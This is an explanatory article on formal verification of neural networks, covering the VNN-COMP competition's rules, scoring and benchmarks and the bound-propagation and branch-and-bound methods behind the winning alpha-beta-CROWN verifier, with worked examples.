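# The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) and the scalability of neural network verification

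## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove statements about what a neural network will output. A typical statement covers a range of inputs. One example is that no small change to a certain photograph alters the label a classifier gives it, and another is that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and flying straight at the network's own aircraft. Programs called verifiers try to prove such statements or find an input that disproves them. Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier whose team works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026,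 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks that verifiers can handle are far smaller than the largest AI systems in use, and a network with two neurons is enough to show part of the reason.

### Networks and properties

To a verifier, a network is a fixed function N. Training is over, the weights no longer change, and N turns a list of numbers x into another list of numbers N(x). It does so in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function in the competition is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. If v stands for the values of one layer, the values of the next are

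v′ = ReLU(Wv + b),

where the matrix W holds the weights and b the biases. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative.

A property, or specification, consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must meet for every input in X.

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic is a table of scores too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how engineers trained neural networks to approximate the table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table takes up more than two gigabytes and the networks less than three megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories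 and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

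Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and the competition still uses them. Property 3 is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here X contains every state in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and at a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on), while the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores.

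Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tested. The proof covers only that box of states and that one mistake, so a network can satisfy the property and still depart from the table elsewhere. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table point by point. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn, which are the cases that matter most. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since a weak left and a strong left can both avoid a collision, and the 2018 paper found that the networks did as well as the table in simulation.

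### Proof, testing and attack

The box in property 3 contains infinitely many states, and a test tries one at a time. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work ran the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they object that this cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. An adversarial attack is a more directed test. It starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step, usually along the network's gradient, to push the network towards a wrong output. Attacks quickly find faults that are easy to find. But Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a failed attack does not prove that no bad input exists, because the search may have missed it.

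Attacks of this kind gave the field its most popular property, local robustness. Take a classifier that outputs one score per class and picks the highest, and an input x that it correctly assigns to class t. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. For an image, an adversary may change every pixel at once, each by at most ε, and the label must stay the same. The ACAS Xu networks choose the output with the lowest score rather than the highest. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one of these networks. At one point they found misclassified neighbours at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exist at 0.025 or 0.01. Such a result holds only around the chosen point. They also tried a global version, which compares two copies of the network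 over all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

A program can settle a claim about infinitely many inputs by checking whether a counterexample can exist. The property is that every x in X leads to an acceptable output, so a counterexample is a single x in X that leads to an unacceptable one. The program writes the conditions for a counterexample as a finite list of constraints: the limits on the inputs, one equation for each neuron, and the forbidden condition on the outputs. It then checks whether any values satisfy all the constraints. If so, the input among those values is a counterexample. If the constraints contradict one another, the property holds. A program can prove such a contradiction in a finite number of steps, whereas no finite number of tests could cover every input in X.

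The two verdicts describe the result of this search, using terms borrowed from programs that solve logical formulas. Sat, short for satisfiable, means that the verifier found a counterexample, so the property is false. Unsat means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved. The desired verdict is therefore usually unsat, which confuses newcomers. The competition's problem files also describe the counterexample, so a robustness file specifies an input that the network assigns to any class other than the correct one.

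A sat verdict can mean that the property is too strict rather than that the network is faulty. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks but concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, because the system strongly favours repeating its previous advisory and the property did not account for this. Checking Property 8 revealed a real defect, an input on which a network contradicted the table.

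A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. Neither guarantee implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but settles nothing. An adversarial attack that reports only counterexamples it has checked never makes a false claim, but it is incomplete because it can never prove that a property holds. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete, but their program rounds numbers as it computes, so it is not strictly guaranteed to be sound.

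### Two cases for every unstable neuron

Without ReLUs, verification would be easy. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the whole network would be one linear function. The search for a counterexample would then be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). But a ReLU follows one linear rule when active and another when inactive. If its input keeps the same sign over the whole of X, only one rule applies, and the neuron is linear there. If its input can be either negative or positive, the neuron is unstable, and an exact method may have to consider both rules.

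Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to prove is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Both neurons are unstable, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 cases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs in this case | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 1 | y = x | no |
| inactive | active | x from −1 to 0 | y = −x | no |
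| active | active | only the boundary x = 0 | y = 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | only x = 0 | y = 0 | no |

The table counts x = 0 on both sides of each split, as solvers do. No case allows a violation, so the verdict is unsat. If the limit had been 0.8, the first row would have produced the counterexample x = 0.9. If X had run only from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron would always be active and the second always inactive, so there would be only one case to check.

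Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of linear cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ. Ten give up to 1,024, and if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. These are upper limits, and many of the cases contain no inputs or almost none, like the last two rows above. The number of unstable neurons depends on the property as much as on the network, because a neuron is more likely to change sign across a wider set of inputs. At another of their five robustness points, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

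Their verifier, Reluplex, postpones the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent while it adjusts them. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the limits on other neurons, and splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine which case applied to all the rest. For property 3, Reluplex made 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight. Among general-purpose solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Today's leading verifiers limit the same explosion in other ways, chiefly by combining bound propagation (computing guaranteed limits on the outputs)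 with branch and bound (splitting where those limits are too loose).

### The NP-completeness proof

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which suggests that even a cleverer method could not avoid the explosion altogether. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield such an algorithm for every question in NP.

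The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses of three terms each, for example

(A or B or B) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D),

and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation gives each variable one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with terms p, q and r becomes

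1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU keeps the value at exactly 1 even when several terms are true. The output neuron adds up the clauses, and the forbidden output is a total equal to the number of clauses, here 3. With B and C true and the others false, the three clauses give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, a counterexample. With everything false, they give 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A verifier that answers the network question has thereby solved the formula.

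One gap remains, because network inputs are real numbers and can lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is one half, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that those neurons let them through. Their replacement computes

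max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and requires the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired the gap in a slightly different way in a later version.)

Sälzer and Lange also replaced the certificate. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself, without showing that its coordinates can be written briefly enough to check in polynomial time. The new certificate lists which neurons are active. Once that list is fixed, the rest is a linear program, so verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs. It does not depend on having many layers, since the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

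### What worst-case hardness implies for a given network

The theorem is about all networks and properties taken together. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, no verifier can settle every instance in polynomial time, and any exact method will take very long on some instances. The theorem implies almost nothing about how hard a particular network is to verify. For example, one competition benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, with much the same construction as in the hardness proof. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026.

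The difficulty of verification also depends on the property being checked, not just the size of the network. The ACAS Xu networks are all the same size, and Reluplex needed about eleven minutes per network for property 3. But it timed out on the one network it checked for property 7, which allows every distance, angle and speed in the system's range. Such a timeout is not evidence for or against the property.

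Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the outputs stay the same. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds.

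## How does the competition test and score verifiers?

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, so the organisers of VNN-COMP compare verifiers by running them on the same problems. An edition takes about five months. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited researchers on 21 February to enter a verifier or propose a benchmark, which is a set of related instances scored together. Discussion of the proposed benchmarks ran from April to June, and the organisers finalised the rules in May. By mid-July, eleven teams had submitted 13 verifiers, since Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ran all of them and presented the results on 24 July at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon.

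Benchmark proposers need not enter a verifier. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers for the networks, the properties and a program that generates instances from a random seed. The final run uses a new seed, so teams cannot prepare for the exact instances.

The teams then vote on each benchmark. It goes into the regular track if at least half of them want it scored, and otherwise into the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. Each track has its own ranking.

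Teams submit their code with scripts that install the verifier, prepare it for an instance and run it. They can test these beforehand through a website that starts a fresh cloud machine, runs the verifier on chosen benchmarks and shows its output live. These tests have become expensive for the organisers, so in 2026 they published the evaluation software for teams to run on their own servers.

### The file formats

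Every verifier reads the same two kinds of file. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of operations together with its weights. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a small logical language for describing counterexamples. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, X stands for inputs and Y for outputs, and each comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. For the earlier two-neuron network, whose output should be at most 1 for x between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

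```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 1.0))
```

The first two lines describe the allowed inputs and the third describes the forbidden output. A robustness file for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is similar, but it has 6,144 limits, two for each of the 3,072 input values, and its output condition joins all the wrong classes with "or".

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no official grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different dialects. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that researchers got round this limit by merging networks before verification, so they did not verify the file that would be deployed. Other gaps in the language led to similar workarounds. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about a controller for taxiing aircraft, compares the network's output with a linear function of its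 input, so its proposers had to add a connection that copies the input into the output.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, and each file declares its networks and the type and shape of their inputs and outputs. A file can refer to several networks, to two copies of one network, or to values inside a hidden layer. With two copies, an author can state monotonicity, for instance that a larger input never produces a smaller output. With two networks of the same structure, an author can ask whether a retrained or compressed network still behaves like the original. The file can also declare that two networks are identical, which lets a verifier reuse the bounds computed for one of them.

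Version 2.0 also requires authors to choose a number type. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact, and version 1.0 did not specify which to assume. Authors can now write "float32" for 32-bit rounded numbers or "real" for exact ones. An author who writes "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the verdict may be unsound for the network as it actually runs. ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so Roy and colleagues defined VNN-LIB in terms of an abstract interface that each version of ONNX can implement.

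All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, and two of those four used ACAS Xu networks. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

### Machines and time limits

The organisers rent the machines from Amazon Web Services, and each team picks one of three types:

| Machine | Processor cores (virtual) | Memory | GPU |
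|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

The three machines cost about the same, roughly three dollars an hour in 2022, so a team that wants a GPU gets fewer processor cores. Ten of the 13 verifiers in 2026 ran on the g5.8xlarge and three on the machine without a GPU. Each verifier had at most one GPU, with 24 GB of memory.

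Proposers set a time limit for each instance, and the rules cap the total for one benchmark at six hours. That allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances of 116 seconds each, and SafeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark, has 1,080 of 20 seconds each. Two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026. LinearizeNN's limits totaled 15 hours, and those of ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, totaled 11.5. Across both tracks, the average limit per instance was just under two and a half minutes.

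A verifier restarts for every instance. Loading its software and acquiring a GPU can take several seconds, which matters when the time limit is 20 seconds. The organisers therefore time each verifier on trivial networks and adjust its time limits to account for this overhead. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum, one of the Stony Brook verifiers, to 10.9 seconds for ACT, from the University of New South Wales.

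### From verdicts to scores

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether sat or unsat, and loses 150 for a wrong one. It earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown". The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when verifiers disagree, any verifier that reports sat must supply a counterexample that the organisers can check.

The points on each benchmark then become a score:

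score = 100 × (the verifier's points) / (the best verifier's points).

A verifier with negative points gets a score of 0, and its rank in a track depends on the sum of its scores. The 2026 results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 instances designed to expose false proofs, illustrate the rule. The table covers the top two verifiers on this benchmark, as well as PyRAT, from the French institute CEA List, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University.

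| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 530 | 100.0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 590 − 150 = 440 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 210 | 39.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 8 | 270 − 1,200 = −930 | 0 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN correctly settled six more instances than Vibecheck, the second Stony Brook verifier, but came second, 17 points behind, because it got one instance wrong. If it had answered "unknown" on that instance, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8.

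With these numbers, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 15/16 (about 94%) likely to be right. This discourages guessing but does not rule it out. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches for the extreme values of a network's outputs and reports unsat if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On LinearizeNN, all 60 of its answers counted as correct, and it scored 100. On cGAN, a benchmark about image generators, it had 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, giving it −110 points and a score of 0.

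The scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a smaller benchmark. In 2026, each of the 12 instances in Cersyve, a benchmark about controllers, was worth 8.3 points, while a safeNLP instance was worth less than a tenth of a point. A verifier can score 100 without solving every instance, as alpha-beta-CROWN did on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark with 38 of 60 solved. Because a verifier's total is the sum of its benchmark scores, one that cannot read a benchmark's networks loses up to 100 points, which favours general programs over specialised ones.

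### How the rules have changed

The first edition, in 2020, had no winner. Teams ran their own verifiers on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so nobody could compare the running times. In 2021 the organisers introduced ONNX, VNN-LIB and cloud machines of equal cost, and ran the verifiers themselves. They also introduced points, whose rules changed twice in the next two years:

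| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample that a simple attack finds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong verdict | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Bonus for speed | yes | yes | no |
| If verifiers disagree | majority vote | valid counterexample decides | valid counterexample decides |

Under majority voting, a verifier that alone found a well-hidden counterexample could be outvoted and lose 100 points for a correct answer. The choice of voting scheme affected who came third in 2021, according to Brix and colleagues' review of the competition's first three years. Since 2022, a single valid counterexample has outweighed any number of unsat verdicts, which rewards thorough search.

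In 2021, the fastest verifier on an instance earned a speed bonus of two points, and the second fastest earned one. To be fair to programs that start slowly, the organisers subtracted startup time. This correction was noisy, and on easy instances it could be larger than the time spent on verification. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that loading one common software library and acquiring the GPU could take five seconds, while some ACAS Xu instances took less than one. The organisers treated all times below one second as equal, and also any two times within 0.2 seconds of each other. The 2022 competition kept these thresholds, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022).

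Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the competition ended its speed bonus that year. Since then, an answer in the last second has earned the same score as an instant one, so developers gain by settling more instances rather than by settling easy ones faster. The penalty for errors also rose in 2023, and a wrong verdict now cancels 15 correct ones instead of ten.

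Two later changes widened the range of problems. In 2024 the organisers split the competition into regular and extended tracks, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The split lets the competition include unusual benchmarks without forcing every team to support them. In 2026, VNN-LIB 2.0 gave an advantage to verifiers that can relate several networks to one another.

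### Tuning

The leading verifiers combine several methods, each with many settings. Some methods divide the inputs into smaller ranges, and others split neurons into cases. Developers must also decide how long to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. The rules let teams choose different settings for each benchmark. In practice, teams have also chosen settings for each network by having the verifier identify it from statistics such as its size.

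Two rules limit this. Teams must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Since 2022, those instances must also be generated randomly. But the random seed normally changes only the properties, not the networks, and for ACAS Xu even the properties are fixed.

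Teams use this freedom to different degrees. The developers of NNV, a Vanderbilt verifier, adapt their approach to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team does no tuning. David Shriver, who entered the verifier Agate, only reduced the number of subproblems processed at once for large networks.

The organisers would like less tuning for two reasons. An engineer with a new network does not know the settings as well as the developers do, so may get much worse results than the developers got in the competition. Tuning also makes progress hard to measure, because a verifier adjusted to this year's benchmarks may do badly on last year's for reasons unrelated to its methods. Brix and colleagues suggested generating random networks as well as random properties, which would force developers to automate how they choose settings. The 2026 organisers still list less tuning among their ideas for future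 editions.

### Limits of the design

The results measure what a verifier can settle in minutes on one machine, usually after its developers have tuned it. Verification times for ACAS Xu originally ranged from seconds to days, and the competition allows 116 seconds. A verifier might settle more instances with a longer limit or a larger GPU, but the scores don't show how many more. Giving up early earns nothing, so developers have reason to keep a verifier running until time runs out. Someone with thousands of properties to check would prefer one that stops early on instances it has little chance of settling.

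The competitors also strongly influence the choice of problems. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from groups that entered a verifier, including seven from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, one of them with outside collaborators. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to competing teams, though none to the winning one. The vote gives some protection, because one team cannot put its own benchmark into the regular track by itself. But a team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its verifier cannot read, so the regular track tends to contain problems that many verifiers can at least attempt.

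Proposers also select instances by difficulty. Brix and colleagues advise them to avoid benchmarks that every verifier can solve or that none can, since neither kind distinguishes between the competitors. For two sets of image classifiers, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed every image that CROWN, an earlier and simpler version of its method, could verify. The percentage of instances solved on such a benchmark therefore does not estimate how many ordinary images a verifier could handle.

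## How does alpha-beta-CROWN prove a property?

CROWN, which the alpha-beta-CROWN team used to filter out easy images, is also the core of the team's verifier. It computes a number that the network's output can never fall below. If that number is high enough, the property holds. Nearly everything else in alpha-beta-CROWN is meant to raise the number when it is too low.

A property can involve several outputs, so the verifier first combines them into one. For local robustness, it subtracts each wrong class's score from the correct class's score in turn and tries to prove that the difference stays positive. The subtraction is linear, so it can act as an extra final layer. Below, f stands for the network with that layer added.

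A network with one input is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

The two neurons, A and B, are both unstable, and f = A − 2B. The property to prove is that f is always above −0.25. It holds because f is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its minimum is 0. A graph would be enough to show this, but nobody can draw one for an image classifier with 3,072 inputs.

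### The search for a counterexample

A verifier usually attacks the network before trying to prove the property, because an attack takes little compute. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient towards lower values of f and moves the input back to the edge of the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. In the example, f falls as x increases from 0.9, so an attack starting there moves to x = 1 and stops with f = 0. This would be a counterexample if the property were that f is always above 0.1, but it does not violate the property being checked, so the verifier has to look for a proof.

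SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier from RWTH Aachen University that took part in 2026, uses the simplest version of this sequence. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if none settles the instance. Alpha-beta-CROWN goes on to split the problem into cases. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), Shi, Jin and colleagues tested it on 23 instances of the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf. PGD found a counterexample to one, and the verifier proved the other 22.

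Attacks also give an upper bound on the number of instances a sound verifier can prove. No sound verifier can prove a property if an attack has found a counterexample to it, so researchers compare the number of proofs with the number of instances where the attack found none. The true maximum may be lower, since an attack can miss a counterexample.

### From intervals to lines

The simplest way to bound a network is to pass intervals through it. In the example, A's input runs from −1 to 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. B's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. These intervals allow A − 2B to be as low as 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, far below the required −0.25. The bound is loose because A = 0, which requires x to be zero or negative, can never occur together with B = 0.5, which requires x = 1.

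Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN avoids much of this looseness by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input. To do so, it encloses every nonlinear function between two straight lines. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU neuron, with a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

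ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be any number α (alpha) from 0 to 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

A slope of 0 is exact for negative z and a slope of 1 is exact for positive z, while a slope in between has some error for both. Stable neurons need no approximation.

The verifier then works backward from the output. It writes f as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron by one of its lines. For a lower bound on f, a neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line. A neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line, because overestimating something that f subtracts makes the result lower. Each line is a linear function of the neuron's input, which is itself a weighted sum of the layer before. The verifier substitutes that sum, collects the coefficients and repeats the step layer by layer until it reaches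 the input. The result has the form

f(x) ≥ a·x + c.

If the allowed inputs form a box of radius ε around a point x₀, the lowest value of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

which needs no search.

In the example, B's limits are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25(x + 1). B has weight −2 and gets this line, while A has weight 1 and gets αx. Hence

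f(x) ≥ αx − 2 × 0.25(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.5.

The right-hand side reaches −1 at x = 1 when α = 0, and at x = −1 when α = 1. Badly chosen slopes therefore do no better than intervals.

The lines depend on the limits l and u. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the verifier computes these limits by treating the neuron as the output and running a backward pass from it, so loose limits in an early layer widen the limits in every later layer.

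An older method, Fast-Lin, always made the two lines of an unstable neuron parallel. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, which let Zhang and colleagues certify radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, certifying a radius took about a minute on one processor core. CROWN can also bound smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid with lines. Its developers later released auto_LiRPA, a library that alpha-beta-CROWN still uses. It runs the backward pass automatically on almost any graph of operations, including those of convolutional networks and transformers.

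### Alpha: optimising the slopes

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so the verifier is free to pick the slope that gives the highest one. In the example, the lowest value of the linear bound is

−0.5 − |α − 0.5|,

which is highest at α = 0.5, where it equals −0.5. A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and the best value of one depends on the others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore adjusted the slopes much as one trains a network's weights. Their method computes the bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. This is alpha-CROWN. It can stop after any number of steps, because the bound is valid even if the slopes are not yet the best ones.

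Earlier verifiers gave the same problem to a linear programming (LP) solver. They used the upper line and both extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, which enclose the ReLU in a triangle. With the same limits l and u, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the LP. So the best bound an LP solver could prove in the example is also −0.5.

Alpha-CROWN can even give tighter bounds than the LP in a deep network, because it can also optimise the slopes in the backward passes that compute the hidden neurons' limits. An LP solver takes those limits as given. Alpha-CROWN's calculations are also matrix operations, which run well on a GPU. Xu and colleagues combined alpha-CROWN with splitting into cases and reported a speedup of about 30 times over basic LP-based verifiers, and up to three times over the best complete verifiers of the time.

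In the example, A's and B's limits are already exact, so they can't be tightened. Proving the property requires a lower bound of −0.25, but no choice of lines gives one above −0.5.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too low, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases, which removes that neuron's approximation error. It then computes a new bound for each case, discards the cases whose bound is high enough, and splits the others on another neuron. The property is proved when no case is left.

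Recomputing the limits of all the other neurons in every case would be slow, so verifiers have usually kept the limits from before the first split. Shi and colleagues, for example, updated only those of the neuron that they split. With that shortcut, the example has the following bounds, each taken over the whole range from −1 to 1:

| Neuron split | Case | Linear lower bound on f | Lowest value |
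|---|---|---|---|
| B | active (x ≥ 0.5) | (α − 2)x + 1 | 0, with α = 1 |
| B | inactive (x ≤ 0.5) | αx | 0, with α = 0 |
| A | active (x ≥ 0) | 0.5x − 0.5 | −1 |
| A | inactive (x ≤ 0) | −0.5x − 0.5 | −1 |

Splitting B proves the property immediately. The best slope for A differs between the two cases, and the split lets the verifier use a different slope in each.

Splitting A first does not help, because B's upper line, the main source of error, is still there. The verifier then has to split B in both of A's cases, so it computes bounds for six cases instead of two. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, poor choices like this repeat at every level, and the number of cases grows very quickly.

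Trying a split on every neuron would take too long, so verifiers rely on quick estimates. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each neuron should raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes actual bounds for BaBSR's top few candidates and picks the best. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each. FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000, and timeouts from six to three.

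Alternatively, the verifier can split the range of an input and recompute all the limits for each half. In the example, splitting at x = 0 works well. For x from −1 to 0, B's input never exceeds −0.5, so B is inactive and f is exactly 0. For x from 0 to 1, B's upper line becomes 0.5x, so f is at least x − 2 × 0.5x = 0. This approach suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For an image with thousands of pixel values, halving the range of one value hardly changes the limits, so the verifier splits neurons instead.

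### Beta: making use of the splits

The bound after splitting A is −1 because CROWN cannot use the condition x ≥ 0, which defines the active case. It takes the lowest value of 0.5x − 0.5 at x = −1, which is outside that case. An LP solver can use the condition, but it is slow.

Wang and colleagues brought such conditions into the backward pass. Take any number β (beta) that is zero or positive. In the active case βx is never negative, so subtracting it from a lower bound leaves a lower bound:

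f(x) ≥ 0.5x − 0.5 − βx = (0.5 − β)x − 0.5.

At β = 0.5 the x-term vanishes and the bound rises from −1 to −0.5. The inactive case works the same way with the sign reversed. β is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight of a penalty for breaking a condition. In a deeper network, the verifier adds the term when the backward pass reaches the layer of the split neuron, which takes little extra time. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts the betas and the slopes together. With the limits l and u held fixed, the best values give the same bound as an LP that includes the split conditions.

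A bound of −0.5 is still too low to prove the property. At x = 0, B's upper line gives 0.25 although B itself is 0, and this error lowers the bound on f by 0.5. No condition on A can exclude x = 0, because that point lies on the boundary between A's two cases and belongs to both. Beta removes the looseness from ignoring a split, but not the error from a neuron that the verifier has not split.

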